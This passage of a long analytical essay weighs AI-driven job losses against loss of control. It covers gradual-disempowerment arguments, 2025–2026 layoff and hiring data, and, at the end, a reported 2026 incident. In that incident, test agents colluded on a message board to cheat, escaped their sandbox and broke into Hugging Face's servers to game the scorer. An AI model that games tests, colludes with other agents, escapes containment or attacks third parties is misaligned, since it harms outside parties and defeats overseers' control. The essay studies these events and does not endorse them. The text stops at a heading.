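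Alexander's logic is sound, and it applies equally to the fear of job losses. If present harm is no evidence against future catastrophe, the lack of mass unemployment in 2021 was no evidence against mass unemployment later. He accepts this, and he expects AI to cause unemployment before long and supports discussing remedies such as a universal basic income. He thinks superintelligent AI is different because people have always misused technology, whereas AI could create an entirely new class of actor whose ethics people only partly control. That novelty is a reason to study superintelligent AI separately, but it does not show that it is more dangerous.

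Present harms can still affect which problem should come first. Help for a worker who lost her job last month does more good now than it would in five years, and officials can see whether it is working. Safety research is also urgent, because it is useless if it comes after a catastrophe. Which of the two can wait depends on how soon dangerous systems are likely to appear, and Coxon expected them within a few years.

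The claim that unemployment can be reversed also needs qualifying. A worker dismissed at 55 may never find comparable work, and a new law ten years later will not give her those years back. Firms that stop training beginners may find a generation later that nobody has the experience to do the job without AI. These losses can be permanent for the people who suffer them, and when millions of people do, the losses deserve more weight than "policy can be reversed" implies. Unlike extinction, though, they leave people alive who can learn from what happened and treat the next generation better.

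Loss of control is not always permanent either. Carlsmith estimates that in three in five cases where AI systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage, humanity does not permanently lose power. The argument from irreversibility applies in full only to the other two in five. If engineers eventually contain a costly failure, both that failure and mass unemployment are recoverable harms, and the more likely one may well deserve to come first.

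The contrast between the two fears also depends on people keeping the political power to change course after AI has taken over much of their work. Workers have often won better treatment by threatening to strike, and governments have had reason to listen to them because much of their tax revenue comes from wages. If firms no longer needed most people's labour, those people might lack the power to reverse a policy that harmed them, even if the law still allowed it.

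## The view that cost-cutting could itself lead to loss of control

Some researchers think it is a mistake to choose between the two fears, because firms using AI to cut labour costs could bring about a loss of control. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and co-authors set out the best-known version in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper. They argued that people could lose their influence over the world even if AI improves only in small steps and no AI system ever tries to seize power, which would be a "passive" loss of control.

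### Why institutions serve people

The argument starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them. A firm has to offer wages that somebody will accept and make things that people with wages want to buy. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Cultures need people too, since beliefs that left their followers unable to work or feed themselves would die out with them. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, criticises much of the paper but calls the point about cultures a great one.

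The blogger jesswhittles, in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, summarises the economic part of the argument that cost-cutting could lead to loss of control. AI systems become able to do most cognitive tasks more efficiently than people, and firms replace workers to save money. After earlier waves of automation, workers moved to other tasks, but this time AI could do those too, so human labour overall would matter less. People would have less influence over the economy as AI systems controlled more of its resources and made more of its decisions. Eventually the economy might stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that people need to survive. For instance, a power company might let the lines to a poor town decay because data centres pay more for electricity.

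Kulveit and co-authors expect pressure to automate in one domain to spread to the others. A government that gets more of its revenue from AI companies has a reason to let them automate more. People who get most of their news from AI systems may come to think that handing decisions to AI is sensible, and vote for it. No AI has to rebel at any stage, because each step gives people something they want, such as lower costs for managers, enjoyable programmes for viewers and quicker advice for ministers.

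### From a staffing decision to a weaker vote

The telephone company described at the start dismissed 360 of its 400 staff. If each earned $30,000 a year, their wages totalled $10.8 million, and a government that took 25% in income and employment taxes collected $2.7 million. The AI system costs a tenth as much as those staff did, so the company's annual profit rises by about $9.7 million. At a 21% tax on profits, the government now collects about $2 million. Its revenue has fallen by about a quarter and now comes from one company that can threaten to move abroad, rather than from 360 voters. This assumes that the company keeps its prices the same and that the workers find no other jobs.

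Before the dismissals, a strike would have left the phones unanswered. A strike by the remaining 40 staff would delay complaints, but most callers would not notice. The dismissed workers also have less to spend, so a firm loses less when they boycott it. They can still vote, but a government that no longer depends on taxing wages for revenue, or on people to staff its offices and army, may have less reason to give them what they vote for, or to hold fair elections.

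One company using AI to cut labour costs cannot make a country lose control over AI. That would require most employers to do the same and too little new work to appear, and there is less evidence for each successive step.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A firm replaces staff with AI to save money | Observed at some firms |
| Dismissed workers lose income | Observed after earlier layoffs |
| Wage income falls across the economy | Conjecture, since new work made up for past losses |
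| Tax revenue shifts from wages to profits | Follows if wage income falls and tax rates stay the same |
| Strikes and boycotts lose their force | A known motive for automation, but conjecture for whole economies |
| Governments pay less attention to voters | Conjecture, drawn from oil-rich states |
| People cannot regain their influence | Conjecture |

The comparison with oil-rich states comes from *Position* (2026), which argues for a "token tax" on AI. Rentier states earn most of their income from a resource such as oil, so they need their citizens' work less. The paper claims that most citizens of three such states, Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the state spends oil money on public jobs and services but gives citizens little say in politics. These two countries may be the better warning, because they show that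 people can live comfortably without much influence. Norway, however, was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This gives some support to the paper's advice to pass the tax early, while governments still have a reason to look after their citizens.

The last step in the argument is the hardest to establish. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. People in that position might still be numerous and prosperous. The paper adds that dependence on AI need not lead to this. A city, for example, depends completely on its water company but can keep the power to replace the directors.

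### Keeping some jobs human

At a 2023 Senate hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that he had called superhuman intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs. People on Twitter mocked Blumenthal, but jesswhittles argues that the two threats may be more closely related than they sound. If AI replaced almost all human work, people might have very little control over the resources they need to survive. This argument relies on assumptions that jesswhittles acknowledges are debatable, including that firms will automate a large majority of valuable work and that people will fail to keep high-level control of the AI systems in the economy.

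The essay proposes reserving certain categories of job for humans, perhaps in politics, infrastructure and parts of the economy, so that humanity retains important kinds of power. It would protect the jobs that carry the most influence, whereas ordinary job protection tries to help the workers who would suffer most. An engineer who can shut down part of the electricity grid would therefore matter more than 360 call-centre staff. The essay also points out that a universal basic income would give people money but not power.

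Reserving jobs for humans could preserve less control than it seems to. A human judge who signs whatever an AI system drafts still has the job, but the system is making the decisions. Reserved jobs would also do little for the bargaining power of everyone else, and the few people who held them might become very powerful. *Gradual disempowerment*, an 80,000 Hours profile for people choosing a career, calls the problem potentially very important but says it is unclear what anyone could do about it.

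A reader of the essay objected that nobody can list everything people might learn to do, since reading and programming were once unknown. New abilities would help workers, but would preserve their bargaining power only if AI could not soon do the same things more cheaply.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. On the "decisive" hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt event, typically caused by a single superintelligent system. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions from many AI systems weaken society over the years, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

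She illustrates the second hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared because AI systems even maintain themselves. A universal basic income has fallen short, partly because corporations resisted the taxes needed to pay for it. Fake videos have destroyed trust in public information, and criminals can break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments busy with their own crises cannot organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

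In Kasirzadeh's scenario, cost-cutting is only one of several pressures that leave society less able to cope with a shock, and the shock itself is an attack. This scenario could therefore happen without the loss of political influence that Kulveit and co-authors describe, and their scenario does not require a sudden collapse.

Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, but Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points out that COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Chin cites the "flash crash" of May 2010. Automated trading had spread through the stock market over several years, and then American share prices lost almost $1 trillion and rebounded in less than half an hour. Both cases show how fast a disruption can spread through a connected system. But share prices recovered, as did most economies within a few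 years, so neither case is evidence that such a collapse would be permanent.

The two hypotheses require different kinds of regulation. Kasirzadeh recommends central, international oversight of the most advanced AI to prevent a decisive catastrophe. To prevent an accumulative one, she wants many regulators to watch their own sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do. Chin points out that gradual loss of control is hard to prevent at its source, because it begins with AI that is good at many tasks, and most people want such AI. Governments would have to act later, on how society uses AI and whether people can still meet their needs.

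### Fewer people to check AI systems

Cost-cutting could also lead to loss of control more directly, even if tax revenue does not fall and votes keep their influence. Firms that replace staff with AI may dismiss the people who would have noticed when an AI system went wrong. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that firms often make quick savings by running down the human skills that keep complex systems governable. It reports that AI-written software was still uneven in quality and depended heavily on people to judge, verify and maintain it.

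For example, suppose AI agents propose 200 changes a day to a company's software, and ten engineers check 20 each. In an eight-hour day, they have 24 minutes per change. If the company keeps only two engineers, each must check 100 changes, with less than five minutes per change. If one change gives an agent a password it does not need, a rushed engineer could easily approve it, though they might have asked why if they had 24 minutes. The company would then have given the agent an opportunity to escape control, but the agent would also need the ability and the inclination to use it.

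The company could use a second AI system to check the first, and that system might be more thorough than a tired engineer. But if the two systems share a weakness, both may miss the same error. The paper also warns that firms are cutting the junior jobs in which people become experts.

Keeping a person in the process may not prevent loss of control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with fully autonomous agents. If the human members mostly pass on the AI's judgements, the team's work could drift away from human values and still win customers because it is faster or better. Counting the people in such a firm would not reveal the problem.

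This route is much more direct than the one through politics, and it leads to the active kind of loss of control. It is also easier to block, since a firm or a regulator can require that enough qualified people check what AI systems do. Unless a regulator requires it, a firm may not pay for those people if outsiders would bear most of the damage from a failure.

### Whether people would resist

People who lose their jobs and influence are unlikely to accept it quietly. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes this his main argument against both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and co-authors. He argues that they treat technology as the main force in history and the public as onlookers. In their scenarios, each change reinforces the next and meets hardly any resistance.

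Jedlička gives examples of workers resisting new technology. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the union of American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. He notes that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise. He also expects countries to follow different paths. The European Union has strong traditions of employment protection and social security, while China's Communist Party can control how firms deploy AI.

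Resistance could even begin before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a break in the course of society that people cause because they expect AI to surpass them. Voters frightened by the prediction of disempowerment might then prevent it from coming true.

Jedlička's criticism is strong against the idea of a smooth decline. It also gives good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be worldwide, since it would have to overcome resistance under every kind of government. His historical examples are weaker evidence that resistance would succeed. He says that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and mechanisation continued. The screenwriters could put pressure on the studios because the studios needed their scripts. If AI could write scripts that audiences liked as much, a strike would cost the studios far less, so workers have the most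 power to resist before firms can do without them.

Kulveit and co-authors also expect governments to use AI for policing, which could help them suppress a revolt. Jedlička thinks they treat conflict too briefly, but he accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

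### Owners and voters

Even if nobody needed human labour, people would still own the companies and elect the governments. Davidson argues that if AI did all the work and earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax more than half of it and give the revenue to people. Consumers with money would still decide which films and books succeeded. He therefore expects a small group of owners, executives and officials to become extremely powerful, while most other people lose influence. He does not see how the leaders of the main AI companies and of countries such as the United States and China would also lose power if their AI systems told them the truth and did what they wanted.

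Davidson guesses that a future in which developers align AI successfully but every human is still disempowered is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He describes his notes as very rough, and the figure is not based on a calculation. Most people could lose control of their society while a few owners could still switch the AI systems off. That would not be a loss of human control over AI, though the dismissed telephone workers might see little difference.

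Legal ownership may protect people less than Davidson expects. Property rights depend on the state that enforces them, and Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name even though he has no say in how the government spends it. Europe's landed aristocracy owned most of the wealth when industrialisation began, but much of the new wealth went to the owners of factories and railways. However, kings and nobles lost power to other people, often after violent struggles, and many of their descendants are still rich. These examples show that formal rights can outlast real power, but not that AI systems would end up with that power.

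Davidson also questions whether handing decisions over to AI would be bad. People can be selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned system might serve their interests better than they do. That is a reasonable argument for taking an AI system's advice, but a weaker one for giving up the means to overrule it, because people could then do nothing if they had misjudged its alignment.

His most practical objection is that a gradual problem gives people time to respond, using much better AI than they have today. This depends on the problem staying gradual. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model of firms that use people and machines. In the model, firms replace staff little by little when a mixture of the two works best. But when firms do best with only people or only machines, a small improvement in AI can suddenly allow machine-only firms to drive human ones out of business.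 Time also helps less if the strikes, votes and taxes people would use to respond are becoming weaker.

### How the probabilities depend on each other

If cost-cutting can lead to loss of control, their probabilities are not independent, and the chance of losing control has two parts:

P(loss of control) = P(harm) × P(loss of control if harm) + P(no harm) × P(loss of control if no harm),

where "harm" means large and lasting harm from cost-cutting. With invented figures, say that the chance of such harm is 40%, and that loss of control has a 10% chance if it happens and a 2% chance if it does not. The total chance of losing control is then 4% + 1.2%, or 5.2%.

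Cost-cutting is still the likelier harm in this example. If every loss of control had to begin with harm from cost-cutting, loss of control could never be the more likely of the two. The view that one leads to the other is therefore compatible with the ranking, but it implies that anyone who becomes more confident that cost-cutting will do great harm should also raise their estimate for loss of control. In the example, if a government halved the chance of harm from cost-cutting to 20%, the chance of losing control would fall by almost a third, from 5.2% to 3.6%.

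That benefit appears only if the harm to workers is a cause of the loss of control. Very capable AI might instead cause both. The two would then tend to occur together, but protecting jobs would not make AI any easier to control.

Mass layoffs could also make loss of control less likely, if they provoked the resistance that Jedlička expects and voters forced companies to slow down. If the chance of losing control after serious harm to workers were 1% instead of 10%, the total chance of losing control would be 1.6%. Halving the chance of that harm would then raise the total to 1.8%. Nobody has data that could show which effect is larger.

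The earlier comparison between spending on workers and spending on control counted only the incomes that retraining and insurance would protect. If cost-cutting leads to loss of control, keeping qualified people in charge of AI systems or preserving workers' bargaining power could reduce both the harm to workers and the risk of losing control. Insurance against lost wages would do much less to prevent loss of control, because it replaces a worker's income without giving her employer or government any new reason to need her.

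## What the labour market shows so far

Most of the steps from layoffs to a loss of political influence are conjecture, but the layoffs themselves are recorded. Employers announce job cuts, payroll companies know whom their clients employ, and government agencies survey firms. By December 2026 these records contained clear signs that some firms were trying to save on wages with AI. Meanwhile, the American unemployment rate was 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

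### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Much of the reporting on AI layoffs relies on Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. It counts the job cuts employers announce by the reason they give, and has listed AI as a separate reason since 2023. According to its *Challenger Report* (2025), employers cited AI for 54,694 cuts in the first eleven months of 2025, just under 5% of the total. Employers announced 1,206,374 cuts in the whole year, according to CME Group, and AI's share was about 4.5%.

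Employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of the total, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of Challenger's latest figures. Total cuts fell by 41% to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026), so the rise in AI's share from 5% to 21% exaggerates the increase in AI cuts. Much of the fall came from government, which announced 92% fewer cuts. The same number of AI cuts would have been 12% of the 2025 total.

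The monthly figures swing too widely for any single month to show a trend. AI's share of job cuts was 7% in January 2026 and 40% in May, when Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) recorded 38,579 AI-related cuts, the most in any month so far. By October the number had dropped to 1,265, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In November it rose to 20,992.

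Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports that consumer-goods makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing AI for November's job cuts, according to Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. A company will take years to carry out such a plan and may revise it, so the count measures planned cuts better than actual job losses.

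The job cuts that employers attribute to AI are also few compared with normal turnover in the American labour market. Employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026 alone, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They announced an average of about 13,000 AI-related cuts a month over the year. Even if every announced cut took place, employers would have blamed AI for fewer than one layoff in 100.

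Economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated in June, without relying on what employers announce, that AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects, Lichtenberg reports. They also estimate that construction employment linked to data centres has grown by 319,000 more than the industry's normal trend since 2022. Those jobs end when the data centres are finished, and few dismissed marketing staff will get them.

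### Why employers' explanations are unreliable

Blaming AI for layoffs can make a company look efficient to investors when the real reason, such as hiring too many people in 2021 or falling sales, might make it look badly run. Gizmodo reports that critics have accused companies of using AI as a scapegoat in this way. More than half of the information-technology companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, mentioned AI and labour together when they presented their third-quarter results to investors.

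*AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports a useful test from Challenger, Gray & Christmas and the labour-data company Lightcast. Under this test, a restructuring plan must name the work that AI changes. If a company can say which tasks its AI system now does and how many people used to do them, its explanation is more credible than if it refers only to efficiency in general.

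Some layoffs are connected to AI even though no AI system takes over the work. Andy Challenger pointed out in April that spending on AI may be taking the money for a job whether or not AI can do the job. A software company that dismisses 50 people to pay for more computing power has cut jobs because of AI without replacing anyone with it. Companies worldwide are spending more than $1 trillion on AI-related investment in 2026, so the need to fund it could explain many of the layoff announcements. Such layoffs would not count as cost-cutting automation, and the jobs might return if the spending slowed.

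Employers also have reasons to keep quiet about replacing staff with AI. Staff who learn of the plan may strike, leave before the system is ready or refuse to help train it. The managers of the telephone company described at the start could avoid this by not replacing people who resign. If 40% of the staff left each year, the original 400 would fall to 240 after one year and 144 after two, with no layoffs to announce. The counts leave out such reductions, so they could be too low as easily as too high.

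### Young workers in AI-exposed occupations

Payroll records show whom firms employ, whatever reasons the firms give. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers. They followed the same firms, which together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people, from January 2021 to June 2026.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI. An exposed occupation has many tasks that current AI can perform or speed up. Their main measure uses an American database of the tasks in each occupation, along with another research team's ratings of how susceptible each task is to automation by language models. That team had used one such model, GPT-4, to produce the ratings. A customer-service agent, who explains bills and logs faults, scores higher than a roofer. The measure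 describes what AI could do in an occupation, but an employer in a highly exposed industry may not use AI at all.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. The researchers say that young people's employment in the exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest (89 rather than 110 for every 100 employed at the start). The gap was 15% in July 2025.

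Across all occupations, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%, not 19%, because growth in less exposed work made up for most of the decline in more exposed work. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10%. Total employment at these firms rose by 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI has not caused widespread job losses across the economy.

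Firms produced the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in occupations highly exposed to AI as in those it affects least. The typical person harmed is therefore a graduate who was never hired and so isn't counted in layoffs. However, the researchers cite a 2026 study by Hyman and others that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed graduates in California.

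### Other explanations for the gap

When ChatGPT was released, the US Federal Reserve was raising interest rates sharply, which made it more expensive for companies to expand, and technology companies were reconsidering how many people they had hired during the pandemic. Either could have reduced the hiring of young programmers without AI, which makes ChatGPT's effect hard for economists to isolate.

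Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table gives their estimates for 22- to 25-year-olds at firms with records going back to 2018. Each estimate is the difference in employment growth between the most exposed fifth of occupations and the least exposed fifth, so they differ slightly from the 19%.

| Adjustment | Gap, in percentage points | Standard error |
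|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a college education | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept widening long after rates peaked. Education could explain much more, because adjusting for it cuts the gap in half. With all three adjustments, the margin of error runs from a gap of about 19 points to a small difference in the opposite direction, so the estimate can no longer rule out that AI exposure makes no difference.

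The education result is hard to interpret. Exposed jobs tend to be graduate jobs, so if AI is harming young office workers, adjusting for education will remove part of the real effect. But something else may be harming graduates, in which case the unadjusted gap overstates AI's effect. The researchers acknowledge both possibilities. They found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree, which is some evidence against the second.

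Earlier over-hiring explains less of the decline in exposed occupations than one might expect. These occupations did relatively well during the pandemic, but by November 2022 they had returned to roughly their earlier position relative to others. If firms had only been undoing a hiring spree, the decline should have ended around then. The gap also remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

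A general shortage of vacancies could still explain part of why young workers in occupations exposed to AI have fared worse. American firms have been hiring and dismissing unusually few people, which affects a 23-year-old looking for work more than a 45-year-old accountant who can stay in her job. Exposed occupations rely more on people who start work at 22 or later, so a hiring slump would hit their youngest workers hardest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they see a similar pattern among 18- to 21-year-olds, though their sample of that group is small.

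The best evidence that AI is responsible for the fall in youth employment comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on whether people mostly have its model Claude do a given kind of task for them or mostly use it as a helper. Youth employment fell in the occupations where having Claude do the work was most common, but there was no such decline in those where using it as a helper was most common. Explanations based on interest rates or remote working would not predict this difference. However, the finding depends on Claude's own classification of its conversations, and the results for helper-type use were less clear in the more recent data.

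The gap is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys, perhaps because the ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they are describing a pattern and have not shown that AI caused it. I think the decline's early start also counts somewhat against AI as the sole cause, since few firms could have reorganised around ChatGPT by 2023.

### France, Ireland and Canada

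French data show much the same pattern. In *Generative AI* (October 2026), Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations where generative AI can most easily perform or assist with tasks. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reported a 28% fall in junior hiring in office jobs.

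Total employment at French firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms. This is compatible with the fall in hiring because fewer contracts were also ending. If a firm of 100 people used to lose and hire 20 a year and now loses and hires 14, it still employs 100 people but takes on six fewer newcomers each year. The hiring result also compares occupations, while the employment result compares firms, so the employment result does not show that something other than AI caused the fall in hiring.

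An Irish government report also found that adjustment to AI had come mainly through hiring and entry, Gizmodo reports. Economists at Stanford's policy institute, SIEPR, cite similar findings on young workers in Britain. The European Central Bank judged in *AI and the US Labour Market* that the effect on total American employment appeared muted so far, but that there was growing evidence of harm to junior workers in highly exposed occupations.

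Canada fits this pattern less well. Tahsin Mehdi and Marc Frenette of Statistics Canada found that employment grew between November 2022 and December 2025 both in occupations exposed to AI and in those that were not, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. Growth was weaker for young people, as in the other countries, but it was also weaker for people without a bachelor's degree. If AI were mainly replacing junior office workers, graduates should have done worse than the rest. Mehdi and Frenette add that generative AI's effect is difficult to separate from other labour market trends. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), the French Treasury (DG Trésor) considers it too early for any study to determine AI's total effect on employment, since the technology is new and most firms still make modest use of it.

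### What firms plan and what they have gained

Some executives have been open about wanting fewer employees. The heads of the software company Shopify and the language-learning company Duolingo told managers to consider AI before hiring anyone. The chairman of the accounting firm PwC said that, because of AI, the firm had dropped a plan to hire 100,000 people by 2026.

Surveys of ordinary firms show milder effects. In early 2026, Genre and Parpais (2026), at the Banque de France, analysed answers from some 7,000 French firms. Two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions, and 31% of the firms using it had already seen productivity gains. The firms expected larger gains and a "moderately negative" effect on employment over the next three years.

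The firms did not expect to cut their prices significantly. If they keep the savings as profit instead, the productivity effect described earlier will be weak because it relies on lower prices, although the firms' owners may spend or invest the money elsewhere.

Banque de France (2026) reports that euro area firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth, at least in manufacturing and services. A growing firm has more money to spend on AI and more reason to hire, so this does not show that AI creates jobs. It is still some evidence against the view that most firms buy AI to cut staff.

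In the United States, 25% of workplaces used AI in late 2026, and another 28% expected to within six months. Many firms have therefore not yet had the chance to learn how many workers they could do without. Even firms that could cut staff may hesitate. The political writer Richard Hanania lists reasons a middle manager might keep people whose work AI can do. The first is that the manager enjoys having someone to boss around.

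### Mass unemployment and the next recession

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Eighteen months later the American rate was 4%, and new claims for unemployment benefit had averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest four-week average on record. American firms shed 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, but one weak month is little evidence of a trend. So far there is no sign of the rise Amodei described, though his five-year window runs until 2030.

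Goldman Sachs expects AI to cause job losses. In October its economist Joseph Briggs estimated that AI could displace up to 9% of American workers, and he found that firms have tended to delay automation layoffs until downturns, as reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never recovered. If AI follows this pattern, low layoffs in a growing economy are weak evidence about what will happen in the next recession.

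Displacement would still have to speed up greatly for Briggs's forecast to come true. Nine per cent of American workers is more than 14 million people, whereas a net loss of 11,000 jobs a month comes to 132,000 a year. The comparison is rough, because many displaced workers would find other jobs and so would not appear in the net figure. But the employment figures of 2026 give little support for displacement on the scale Briggs expects, and the case for it rests mainly on the history of earlier technologies and on forecasts of better AI.

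Workers displaced from AI-exposed jobs take about five weeks longer to find new work, and those aged 35 and over suffer most, according to *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In the earlier example of so-so automation, a delay of that length cancelled out roughly a year of the firm's savings.

Modest harm from cost-cutting, such as a harder start for young office workers or a longer search for people who lose their jobs, is thus clearly more likely than loss of control. Firms are trying to save on wages, and some people are probably worse off already. The evidence is much weaker for large and lasting harm, which is the fairer comparison with a serious loss of control.

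The evidence would be stronger if firms dismissed more experienced workers in exposed occupations, or if those occupations failed to recover from a recession while others did. Either would show that the damage had spread beyond people looking for their first job. Tax records could also show whether the young people firms did not hire in 2023 still earn less in 2030, which would mean they had suffered a lasting loss and not just a delayed start. If hiring instead picks up across the economy and the gap for young workers closes, much of what now looks like the effect of AI was probably an ordinary shortage of vacancies.

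## What the 2026 incidents with AI agents show

The evidence on jobs consists of modest harm so far and forecasts of much greater harm. Until July 2026, there was little evidence of either kind for loss of control outside experiments, apart from accidents such as the deleted database described earlier. That month, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, each discovered that AI agents they were testing had attacked people or computers unconnected to the test. Both incidents did little lasting damage, and people regained control of the agents, but they show that loss of control has already happened in a mild form.

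### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software. An agent passes a task by retrieving a hidden answer from the program it is told to attack. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that it had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure how well they could hack. It had also cut the agents off from the internet, leaving them only an internal service for installing software.

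Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The test contained 898 tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever answered 198 of them correctly, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed once they began to help each other.

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. On 8 July an agent that had found no legitimate way to solve its task left a message in the software service, where other agents could read it, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry into what followed by METR, which assesses the risks of AI models, and the safety organisation Redwood Research. From 7 to 13 July about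 1,200 agents used the service as a message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

The agents reached the internet on 8 July through a previously unknown flaw in the software service. Two days later one of them found log-in details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and on 11 July agents began running their own commands on the company's servers. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August.

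None of this improved their scores. The agents had worked out how to produce the hidden answers within four hours of setting up the board, but a research paper about ExploitGym led them to expect that the scoring program would reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked and trick it. OpenAI's version of the test had no check for cheating. An agent that submitted its answer would have received full marks, as MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* notes in its account of METR's full report.

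### What harm followed and how it ended

Five days before OpenAI admitted its part, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with public models and datasets, but was still checking whether the intruder had reached any customer's data. OpenAI later added that the agents had downloaded four private collections of Hugging Face's code and used four accounts on other companies' services. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace its credentials and hire outside investigators. The damage disclosed by the two companies is far below $1.4 billion, the threshold at which Stix and colleagues call a loss of control "bounded", so on their scale this incident was a "deviation".

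Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that METR had identified as coordinating the others. OpenAI had not ended the attack on purpose, and the investigators thought some outside process had probably killed the agents. Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion with its own AI tools, shut out the remaining agents on 13 July without knowing whose they were. It had first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests, so it used GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download and run.

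On 19 July, OpenAI's security staff received an alert about the company's own network. Agents had by then gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. The alert led staff to find Hugging Face's credentials among the agents' files the next day, and they realised that the two companies were investigating the same intruder. OpenAI stopped the test, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model.

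OpenAI could have switched the agents off at any time, but it took 11 days from their first access to the internet in July to notice what they were doing. The stricter international definition, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible, clearly does not cover this case. The European definition arguably does, because OpenAI was not reliably directing its models during those 11 days. Hugging Face was in a worse position because it could lock the agents out but could not turn them off.

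### Whether the agents went "rogue"

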